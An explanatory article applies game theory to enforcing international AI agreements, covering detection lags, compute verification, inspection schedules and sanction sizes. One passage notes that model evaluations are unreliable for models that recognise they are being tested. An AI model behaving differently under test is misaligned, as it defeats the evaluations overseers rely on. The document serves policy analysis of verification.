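# Enforcing international AI agreements when violations are found late or cannot be proved

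## The enforcement problem and the quantities that describe it

An international AI agreement is a commitment by states, or by the firms that build AI systems, to limit what they develop or how they develop it. Enforcement is whatever gives the members a reason to keep that commitment when they would otherwise benefit from breaking it. The members have to police the agreement themselves, because states can expect little outside help. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction, and a state whose opponent ignores the judgment can turn only to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

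Suppose that two countries agree to cap the computing power used to train any one AI model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Country 1 then starts a larger run in an undeclared data centre. This is a *violation*, an action that the agreement forbids. Country 2 may not find out for months, or it may find out but have no evidence it can show to anyone else. By the time it responds, Country 1 may have finished the model.

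Country 1 faces a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In this example, mutual compliance is worth 1 per month to each country, and an open race is worth 0. A country that violates while the other complies gets an extra 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The complying country falls behind and does worse than in an open race. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, and only their ratios matter for what follows.

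| Monthly payoffs (Country 1, Country 2) | Country 2 complies | Country 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 complies | 1, 1 | below 0, 1.5 |
| Country 1 violates | 1.5, below 0 | 0, 0 |

If Country 2 complies, Country 1 gets 1 by complying and 1.5 by violating. If Country 2 violates, Country 1 gets less than 0 by complying and 0 by violating. Country 1 therefore does better by violating either way, and the same is true for Country 2, so in a one-month game both violate and get 0.

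Two of these quantities recur throughout. The *compliance benefit*, b = 1, is what a member gets per month from mutual compliance rather than a race, such as a lower risk of disaster and money not spent on keeping up. The *violation gain*, g = 0.5, is the extra amount it gets per month by violating while the others comply. A government that sees no danger in racing has a small or negative b and would have no reason to sign.

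### How later losses deter present gains

Because the countries face each other every month, Country 2 can make its future conduct depend on what Country 1 does now. It can comply until evidence of a violation appears and race from then on. Game theorists call this a *trigger strategy*, a rule to comply until a stated signal appears and then stop cooperating, either permanently, as here, or for a time.

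Whether the threat works depends on how much Country 1 cares about later months. The *discount rate*, r, is how fast future payoffs lose weight, and the *discount factor*, δ, is the weight today of a payoff one period away. In the running example, r is 1% per month, so δ = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A payoff a year away keeps about 89% of its weight, and one 70 months away keeps about half. r reflects impatience and also the chance that the agreement ends for unrelated reasons, such as a change of government or a technical advance that makes a compute cap meaningless.

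Suppose first that Country 2 notices every violation at once and starts racing the following month. A month of cheating brings Country 1 an extra 0.5. It then loses 1 in every month that follows, and a stream of 1 per month that starts next month is worth 1/0.01 = 100 today. Cheating fails to pay as long as

g ≤ b/r,

which in the example reads 0.5 ≤ 100. This is the simplest form of the *deterrence condition*, the requirement that complying pays more than violating.

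The margin is so wide that enforcement is hardly a problem when detection is certain and the response is immediate. But if the response is late, the violator collects g for every month of delay and discounts the loss of b more heavily because it comes later. If the evidence is weak, the response may never come, or may target an innocent country. And if the secret run produces a decisive lead, the race that follows is no longer worth 0 to the violator, because it starts ahead.

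The calculation also holds only if there is no known last month. If both countries knew the date on which the cap would lapse, no later loss could deter cheating in the final month. Both would expect that cheating, so nothing would deter it in the month before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. How an agreement ends therefore affects whether members comply before then. Under one design, the limits last for a fixed period, and members may withdraw early only in extraordinary circumstances. After that period, an organisation founded at the outset specifies the conditions under which AI development can safely proceed. Since the limits do not simply lapse when the period ends, members cannot count back from a last month.

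### Detecting, proving and punishing

"Catching" a cheat can mean detecting a violation, proving it or punishing it, and these do not always happen together. Country 2 detects a violation when it obtains evidence of it. It proves the violation when that evidence would convince someone else. It punishes the violation when a sanction takes effect.

Suppose the forbidden run begins on 1 January, Country 2 first has evidence of it on 1 July, from satellite images and electricity records, and trade restrictions start on 1 October. The *detection lag*, D, is the time from the start of the violation until the other members have evidence of it, here six months. The *implementation delay*, ℓ, is the time from that evidence until a sanction or other response takes effect, here three months. The *total lag*, L = D + ℓ, is therefore nine months, during which the violator gains from the violation and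 faces no response. In the running example, Country 1 has gained 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 by then, before discounting. Better monitoring shortens D but not ℓ, which depends on how quickly governments can agree and act.

Country 2 may detect a violation and still be unable to prove it. Its evidence may come from an informant it cannot expose. The evidence may also fit an innocent explanation, because chips running an existing model draw power and give off heat much as chips training a new one do. An *unverifiable violation* is one that members may suspect or even observe but cannot prove to one another or to a third party. The lack of proof matters less when there are only two members, because Country 2 can act on its own belief. In a coalition of thirty, it has to persuade the others, and an accused country that is innocent needs some way to show it.

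Two probabilities describe how good the evidence is. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a violator triggers an alarm, and the *false-alarm probability*, q, is the chance that an honest member does. Their ratio, p/q, is the *likelihood ratio*, written l (distinct from ℓ, the delay). A system that flags 60 of every 100 violators and 5 of every 100 honest members has a likelihood ratio of 12. One that flags 60 of every 100 in both groups has a ratio of 1, so its alarms don't help distinguish violators from honest members. Members can usually raise the ratio by watching for longer. The *review period*, t, is the number of periods over which they collect evidence before acting on it, and a longer review period adds to the total lag.

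False alarms also affect the decision to join. The *participation condition* requires that a country be better off joining than staying out. If a country expects to lose more than 1 per month on average to wrongful penalties, the loss exceeds b, and the country is better off outside the agreement even if it never meant to cheat. One response is *graduated sanctions*, which start small and rise with the severity, repetition or certainty of violations.

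A *breakout* is a violation in which a secret advance, if not answered in time, gives the violator a lead that later sanctions cannot undo. The *response window*, w, is the period after a breakout begins during which detecting it still allows an effective response. If w is four months, then with the six-month detection lag above, Country 2's sanctions would come too late to remove Country 1's lead, whatever their size, though they could still make Country 1 poorer.

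### Whether AI rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma

All of this assumes that g is positive, meaning that a country gains by cheating on a partner who complies. That may not be true, because an AI system built in haste could also endanger the country that builds it. A government might then prefer to comply as long as it was sure the other side would too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the US policy research organisation RAND, models how payoffs affect whether two countries race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The two countries are identical and choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them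 develops AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, its gain from adopting the technology afterwards. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

To show where the change occurs, this example adds three assumptions to RAND's: a country that accelerates alone always wins, two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, and AGI built at the accelerated pace reduces each country's payoff by c. With A = 10 and B = 4, each country's expected payoff is 7 if both keep to the baseline pace.

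| Payoff to one country | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 8 | 6 |
| Both keep the baseline pace | 7 | 7 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| The other accelerates alone | 2 | 0 |

With c = 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma, since accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does. With c = 4, a country whose rival holds back gets 7 by holding back and 6 by accelerating, while a country whose rival accelerates gets 0 by holding back and 3 by accelerating. Each country's best reply is then to match its rival, and game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. The switch comes where c equals half the difference between A and B, which is 3 here.

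In an assurance game, the violation gain is negative, so a country that trusts its partner needs no sanction to deter it. The agreement can still fail if one country fears that the other is violating it. With c = 4, a country should accelerate once it thinks the chance that the other is accelerating exceeds one in four. Monitoring is then useful mainly because it reassures, and a false alarm can do more damage than a missed violation because it can start a race that neither side wanted. Heavy automatic penalties would therefore be a poor fit.

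It is hard to tell from outside which game the United States and China are in, and two of RAND's assumptions limit how far the model can settle the question. The model assumes that some country is certain to develop AGI, so it does not cover an agreement under which nobody does, which is the aim of the MIRI draft. It also assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the risks. Real governments may disagree, and one could face a prisoner's dilemma while the other faces an assurance game. Public statements point both ways. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports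 that President Trump worried aloud the same day that the technology "may be too super". Neither remark reveals much about what either government would do under a working cap. The running example keeps g at 0.5 because that is the harder case for deterrence. A sanction large enough for a prisoner's dilemma is more than large enough where cheating brings no gain anyway, though the warning about false alarms still applies.

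### Agreements and proposals as of December 2026

Of the arrangements now under discussion, only the MIRI draft includes sanctions, and no government has adopted it. The draft would set up a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would back these limits with economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of forbidden development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

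Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, and neither version limits development. Bessent expected the two sides to also exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

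Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of their content, timing or application. These understandings set no penalty for a breach. For the most part, they also do not yet define what a breach would be, and without a definition there is no starting point from which to measure a detection lag.

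The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September, is more specific, but it is voluntary and includes only one government and six American firms. Each firm commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a supervising committee of its board. The long extracts in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* include no penalty for a firm that falls short. The government appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each firm picks its own. The White House announced on 3 December that the firms are to hire their auditors by 31 December and that each will aim to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers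 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those reviews could in time produce evidence of a breach, but the firm's own board would decide how to respond.

The United States could sanction China by restricting its access to advanced chips, but it already uses such restrictions to compete with China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access further, including to computing power that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent on a "paucity of orders" even for that chip. A restriction that applies whether or not China complies with an agreement cannot deter violations. For chip controls to work as a sanction, Washington would first have to relax them while China complied, so that it could reimpose them after a violation.

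## Estimating which violations can be detected, and how late

Applying the deterrence condition requires estimates of how long a violator benefits from a violation and how likely the violation is to be detected. A designer can collect these in a table with a row for each violation and columns for the likely evidence, the detection lag D, the detection probability p and the false-alarm probability q. Five rows cover most of what an AI agreement might forbid: running an undeclared data centre, training above the limit in a declared one, keeping a hidden stock of chips, doing banned research on algorithms, and breaking a safety commitment, such as a promise to test a model before release. Published estimates exist for only a few of the cells.

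### Where the evidence comes from

Most proposals start with the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

In chip accounting, members record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. A chip that is not where the register puts it is evidence of a violation. Few factories need watching, because the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Chips sold before the agreement are harder to follow, because members have to use declarations and sales records to work out where they went.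 The United States could begin some of this work in about a year by introducing the checks on its chip exports described in Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

Facility inspection is simpler still. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin inspections immediately if they granted each other access. Most of the other methods in their survey need years of research first.

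Training records can show what chips are doing, which a chip count cannot. In a method called compute accounting, the operator logs every job. Inspectors can check the log by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, or by comparing the log with the power use of the operator's data centre. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

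The log for a large centre has to be nearly complete, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a declared centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, would take about 700,000 chip-hours. The centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors must account for more than 90% of them to rule out a forbidden run in that month. To rule out a run spread over a year, they must account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours.

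Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Without much more research, a determined state could probably get around all three.

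The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. All three need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Rewards may encourage people to report. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies can work without the target's consent, but other members cannot easily check what they report.

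The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the technology to monitor data centres would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Both can be right if the one to two years begin only when somebody funds the work.

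### What the evidence would catch

Satellite imagery works well for finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The figure is based on one analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling similar to that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

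The MIRI draft's cap is low enough that an undeclared data centre could break it while being far too small for satellites to find reliably. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a state actively hiding even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

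Electricity records can also point to a data centre, because it draws a high, steady load. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and US officials have identified 137 of them in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Monitoring that relied on power use would therefore often mistake mines for data centres.

The best starting point for estimating hidden chip stocks is a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. Further tracing might reduce the number unaccounted for to around a million, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and expects that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. On Epoch's count, the missing 1.5% would still be about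 300,000 chips. The chance of finding a particular stock that a government has hidden could be much lower than these percentages, which measure how much of the world's stock members could find.

Research on algorithms needs far less equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher calls that amount of computing "effectively undetectable". Some ideas have to be tested at scale to show whether they work, and those larger experiments are easier to notice. Members can also monitor researchers, because only some thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. This monitoring will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, since fewer humans will know about a secret project and be able to report it.

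Evidence that a developer has broken a safety commitment comes mostly from audits, tests of the model and staff who speak up. Inspectors have to confirm that the model they test is the one in use, and they need tests that measure the right thing. Scher warns that evaluation methods are not yet reliable for models that recognise a test. A suspicious result therefore proves little by itself, but it is a reason to investigate further.

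The table below combines these findings. "Gap" marks a figure that the designer still has to estimate. The lag entries are based on how each kind of evidence arises.

| Violation | Likely evidence | Detection probability (p) | Detection lag (D) | False-alarm probability (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centre | Satellite images, power records, informants | High above 10 megawatts without concealment; low for small sites | Gap; construction may be visible before any violation starts | Gap; other heavy power users look similar |
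| Over-limit run in a declared centre | Training records, sensors, reruns of logged jobs | Gap; Harack and colleagues rate such rules unverifiable today | Time to the next check of the records | Gap; incomplete logs could raise alarms |
| Hidden chip stock | Mismatch between production records and chip counts | Gap; owners known for about 78% of chips | Time to the next stocktake, or longer for chips sold before the agreement | Gap; lost or scrapped chips could raise alarms |
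| Algorithmic research | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, unexplained progress | Very low for small experiments | No upper limit | Gap; permitted research looks similar |
| Breach of a safety commitment | Audits, model tests, whistleblowers | Gap | Time to the next audit or a visible accident | Gap; experts may disagree about a test result |

The column for false alarms has the fewest entries. A designer can fill part of it by running the monitoring system on sites that everyone agrees have no prohibited activity and counting the alarms. Members could do this before they sign the agreement.

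### Violations that stay unverifiable

Some violations leave almost nothing to observe. An experiment on eight chips needs no special building or power supply, and its result may be an idea that one person can remember. The other members may never learn of the experiment unless somebody talks.

Dual use causes a different difficulty, because members can see the activity but not its purpose. Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, gives an example from biotechnology in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for the security website War on the Rocks. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of AI chips may likewise serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

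A member may also be unable to show good evidence for reasons other than protecting an informant. A full training log, for example, could reveal a company's methods to its competitors. A small panel that both sides trust could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only its conclusion. Daley proposes a panel like this for sensitive tests of verification methods, and members could also use one to hear accusations. It would help only if members believed its findings without seeing the evidence.

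Designers can reduce the problem by forbidding something that is easier to prove. Turning inspectors away is easy to observe, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Similarly, Scher argues that if laboratories have to register their research plans in advance, a researcher who deliberately avoids registration can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. But these duties bind only the organisations that members know about, so a secret project remains as hard to find as before.

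### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

More access would fill some of the gaps in the table, but it would also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this conflict as a main reason arms control is rare. In Daley's summary of their work, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a crisis or war. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

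Daley argues that an improvement in one part of AI verification can worsen another. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors see. Its partner becomes less sure of its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the original fear. Better software may not break the cycle, because a program that can find a forbidden run in the data can also infer a laboratory's schedule from it. The inspected country also has to consider what later software might extract from records it hands over now.

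Detecting violations with more certainty can require more access than a state wants to give, as in the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley says the number of inspections was not their only disagreement, so the case does not show that this dispute alone prevented a full ban.

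Harack and colleagues also treat the conflict as the central political problem for some agreements, but they think engineering can ease it. Their scheme combines special-purpose hardware in each data centre with a jointly verified centre that checks the records without revealing them. Ideally, an inspector would learn only whether the operator had complied, so a stricter check would not have to expose more information. Baker and colleagues favour similar tools but emphasise that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

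Daley wants such tools too but doubts that they can remove the conflict. Even a series of bare compliance reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and researchers have shown that they can measure and reduce such leaks on only six limited tasks. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections to gather intelligence. It is hard to say who is right until someone tests a complete system against a capable state. The cycle is also weaker for some methods than for others. For example, a whistleblower channel can raise p without giving foreign inspectors a view of every computation.

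### How inspection dates set the lag

At a declared site, D depends largely on the inspection calendar. Suppose inspectors come every six months on known dates and find any violation under way. A country can then time its violation to start just after one visit, which gives it six months until the next, the detection lag in the running example. If it started on a random day, the lag would average only three months.

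Inspectors could instead visit at random, with each day equally likely and an average of one visit every six months. The violator then gains nothing by choosing its start date, but it still has six months on average before a visit. The chance that more than T months pass before a visit is e^(−T/6), which is 37% for six months and 14% for a year. If the response window were seven months, visits on known dates would always come in time, but random visits would come too late 31% of the time. Nuclear inspectors similarly set their timetable by how soon material could become a weapon.

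Random visits are better than visits on known dates at catching short violations. A three-month run can fit between two known dates, and if it leaves no trace, inspectors never find it. With random visits at the same average rate, there is a 39% chance that at least one takes place during the run. Tamper-proof records help with either schedule, because inspectors can use them to check what happened between visits.

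Inspectors cannot realistically visit a large data centre often enough to keep up with training runs, because 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue during training, since a system that detects a run only after the operator has trained and copied the model gives no warning.

Game theorists have studied whether inspectors gain by keeping their dates secret. Suppose that there are still two inspections a year, one on the last day and one on a secret date. The violator picks a start date and wants as much time as possible before the next inspection. Diamond (1982) analysed games of this kind in which the violator cannot observe the inspections. With time measured in years, the inspector's best policy here is to draw the secret date x with probability density 1/(1 − x) between 0 and 1 − 1/e, which falls in mid-August. If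 the violator starts at any time y in that span, its expected time before detection is

−(1 − y) ln(1 − y) + ∫ (x − y)/(1 − x) dx = 1/e,

where the integral runs from y to 1 − 1/e. The logarithmic term covers the case in which the secret inspection has already happened, so that the violator has until the end of the year. The integral covers the case in which it is still to come. The answer is the same for every y, so no start date in the span is better than another, and a later start leaves even less time before the final inspection. The expected lag is 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, compared with six months when the violator knows the dates.

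This improvement disappears if the violator notices the inspections, as the staff of a data centre would. If the secret visit comes x months into the year, the violator can toss a coin to decide when to start. On heads it starts on 1 January and goes undetected for x months, and on tails it starts just after the visit and goes undetected for 12 − x months. The average is six months whatever date the inspector picks, so a publicly known visit in the middle of the year works just as well. Secret dates are therefore most useful for checks that the other side does not notice, such as a review of electricity records. Avenhaus and Canty (2005) studied the version of the game in which the violator can react to each visit, allowing also for false alarms and missed violations.

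Visits that miss a violation lengthen the detection lag under any of these calendars. If each visit has an independent 60% chance of finding the violation, inspectors need an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, visits to find it. The mean detection lag then rises from six months to ten, whether the visits come on known dates or at random. Adding the three months it takes to implement a sanction, the total lag in the running example rises from nine months to 13, and Country 1's gain before discounting rises from 4.5 to 6.5.

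## Setting the size of a sanction that arrives late

A penalty equal to Country 1's undiscounted gain, 6.5 for the 13-month lag, would be slightly too small to deter it, because Country 1 collects the gains first and bears the penalty later. The penalty must also be larger if some violations are never found. Both corrections are easy to calculate in the simplest case, where members can prove what they find, honest members never trigger an alarm, and the violator's gains stop once the sanction starts. The last assumption fails if a secret run gives Country 1 a lasting lead.

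### The longest lag that ending cooperation can deter

The simplest sanction available to Country 2 is to stop complying for good. Suppose Country 1 starts violating now and Country 2 starts racing L months later. Until then, Country 1 collects an extra g per month. After that, it loses b per month. A payoff L months away has a weight of e^(−rL) today, so the two amounts are

gain = (g/r)(1 − e^(−rL)) and loss = (b/r)e^(−rL).

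Cheating does not pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by r·e^(rL) turns that condition into g(e^(rL) − 1) ≤ b, or

rL ≤ ln(1 + b/g).

In the running example, b/g is 2 and the right-hand side is ln 3, or about 1.1. The longest lag at which the threat still deters is therefore about 110 months if r is 1% per month, 22 months if r is 5% and 11 months if r is 10%. With a lag of 13 months, the threat deters at the two lower rates but not at 10%.

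The required sanction depends on the lag and the discount rate only through their product, so halving either has the same effect. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) established this equivalence for repeated games in which players observe each other perfectly. It does not hold when the evidence is imperfect, and faster reporting can then make cooperation harder.

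An error in r matters more than an error of the same proportion in b or g. If r is twice as high as the designer thought, the tolerable lag halves. If g is twice as high, so that b/g is 1 instead of 2, the tolerable lag falls by 37% (from 110 months to 69 at the lowest rate).

### The smallest penalty that deters

Country 2 also loses its own benefit from mutual compliance if the agreement ends, so members may prefer a one-off penalty, after which everyone complies again. Let S be the violator's loss from the penalty, valued when the penalty takes effect and in the same units as b. A penalty of 6 is then as bad for the violator as losing six months of mutual compliance.

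Suppose Country 1's violation lasts L months, and at the end of that time the members impose the penalty with probability p, the chance that they have found the violation. The expected penalty, discounted to the present, has to be at least as large as the gain:

p·S·e^(−rL) ≥ (g/r)(1 − e^(−rL)).

Solving for S gives the smallest penalty that deters:

S ≥ (g/(rp))(e^(rL) − 1).

With r at 1% and a lag of 12 months, S must be at least 6.4 if detection is certain and 12.7 if members find only half of all violations. With a lag of 24 months and the same 50% chance of detection, S must be at least about 27.

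Ending cooperation for good is a special case. The violator loses b per month from then on, a loss with a present value of b/r when cooperation ends. Putting S = b/r and p = 1 into the formula gives b ≥ g(e^(rL) − 1), the condition derived above. For any p, the condition is rL ≤ ln(1 + pb/g), so lowering p from 1 to 0.5 cuts the longest tolerable lag at a 1% discount rate from 110 months to 69.

| Discount rate per month | S needed: L = 12, p = 1 | S needed: L = 12, p = 0.5 | S needed: L = 24, p = 0.5 | Cost to the violator of ending cooperation (b/r) |
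|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4 | 12.7 | 27 | 100 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 16.4 | 46 | 20 |
| 10% | 11.6 | 23.2 | 100 | 10 |

At a 1% discount rate, permanently ending cooperation is a far larger penalty than the members need, and a temporary suspension would be enough. A suspension of N months penalizes the violator by (b/r)(1 − e^(−rN)), so Country 2 could impose a penalty of 12.7 by racing for about 14 months and then returning to compliance. At 10%, even a permanent end to cooperation is too weak in all three cases.

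The formula assumes that an undetected violation stops after L months. It also works for a violation that continues, as long as members get a new and independent chance p of catching it every L months. The penalty then already removes the expected net gain from each L-month period. But if members get only one chance to catch a violation, and a missed violation can continue forever, the required penalty rises to (g/(rp))(e^(rL) − p). With a 12-month lag and p = 0.5, the penalty is 63 instead of 12.7. A single thorough audit at the start of an agreement is therefore a poor substitute for repeated checks, even if each check is no more reliable than the audit.

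### Why a limit on penalties is also a limit on the lag

Over a 24-month lag, a violator gaining 0.5 per month accumulates 12. The violator gets these gains before the penalty arrives, so the penalty must rise to 13.6 to offset them. Members find only half of the violations, so the penalty must then double to about 27.

At a discount rate of 10%, the accumulated gain is still 12, but the late payment raises the required penalty to 50, and imperfect detection raises it to 100. Cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 then reduces the penalty to 23, while making detection certain reduces it only to 50. At 1%, the two changes reduce the penalty by about the same amount.

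No coalition can raise S indefinitely. A trade embargo costs the target no more than the trade was worth. A restriction already in place for other reasons, such as American chip controls on China, adds nothing to S. A fine is also limited because the violator has to agree to pay it. If refusing only ends the agreement, a country will refuse any fine above b/r, which is only 10 when r is 10%.

If the largest feasible penalty is S_max, the formula can be turned around to give the longest lag that the agreement can tolerate:

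L ≤ (1/r) ln(1 + r·p·S_max/g).

With r = 1% and S_max = 10, members have about 18 months if they find every violation and 9.5 months if they find half. In the second case, they need three months to put sanctions in place, so they have to find the violation within 6.5 months. Inspections every six months would barely be enough. A designer who knows what penalties members could impose can use this calculation to set the inspection schedule.

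### When members learn of a violation at different times

Members of a coalition rarely learn of a violation at the same time. One member's intelligence service may learn of a secret training run within weeks, while others hear of it a year later. Kinateder's *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (2009) studies cooperation among players who observe each other perfectly but with different delays.

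In Kinateder's example, three players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 per period if all cooperate and 1 if none does. A player who defects gets 4 if both others cooperate and 2 if only one does. Everyone follows a trigger strategy, defecting permanently after seeing a defection. Player 2 and each of the other players see each other's choices immediately, but players 1 and 3 see each other's choices one period late.

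If player 2 defects, both others respond in the next period. Player 2 gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later period, so defecting is not worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. If player 1 defects, only player 2 responds in the next period, and player 3 follows one period later, so player 1 gets 4, then 2, then 1 in every later period. Deterring player 1 requires δ to be at least about 0.414, the positive solution of δ² + 2δ = 1, so player 1 has to be more patient than player 2 for the same threat to work.

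Longer delays between some pairs of players raise the threshold further, but never above 1/2, as long as at least one other player sees each defection immediately. That player's response cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so the defector profits for only one period however long the others take to find out.

Cooperation is much harder to sustain if every party learns of a violation late. Kinateder's payoffs have the same ratio of compliance benefit to violation gain as the running example, so the maximum-lag formula applies. If a violator gains for k periods before anyone responds, the discount factor δ must be high enough that δ^k is at least 1/3. For k = 12, δ must be at least 0.91.

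For an AI agreement, it therefore matters which member detects a violation first. If the United States detects a Chinese violation within a month and its response alone makes the violation unprofitable, it hardly matters that thirty allies take a year to agree. If a small member detects it first and that member's withdrawal does the violator little harm, the relevant lag lasts until the members with leverage have the evidence.

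Responding early is also harder when punishment harms those who impose it. For such games, Kinateder constructs a different strategy, in which players who know about a defection continue as before until everyone knows. All then punish together, and the punishers are later rewarded for their losses. Waiting for the slowest observer delays punishment, but sufficiently patient players can still sustain cooperation with any finite delay. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2013) extends results of this kind to random lags.

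### Experiments on slow responses and late punishment

Laboratory experiments fit the theory that slow responses weaken cooperation. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play a prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs for 60 seconds at a time, with a new partner each time. When players could see and react to each other's moves immediately, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When the 60 seconds were divided into eight rounds, a player could profit from defecting for up to 7.5 seconds before the partner reacted, and cooperation was less than half as common. It almost disappeared when players chose only once.

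Further sessions varied the number of rounds from two to 60, and cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the rounds grew longer. The players knew when each game would end, so the standard theory of repeated games predicts no cooperation. Evidently, people do not always reason backwards from a known last round as strictly as the theory assumes.

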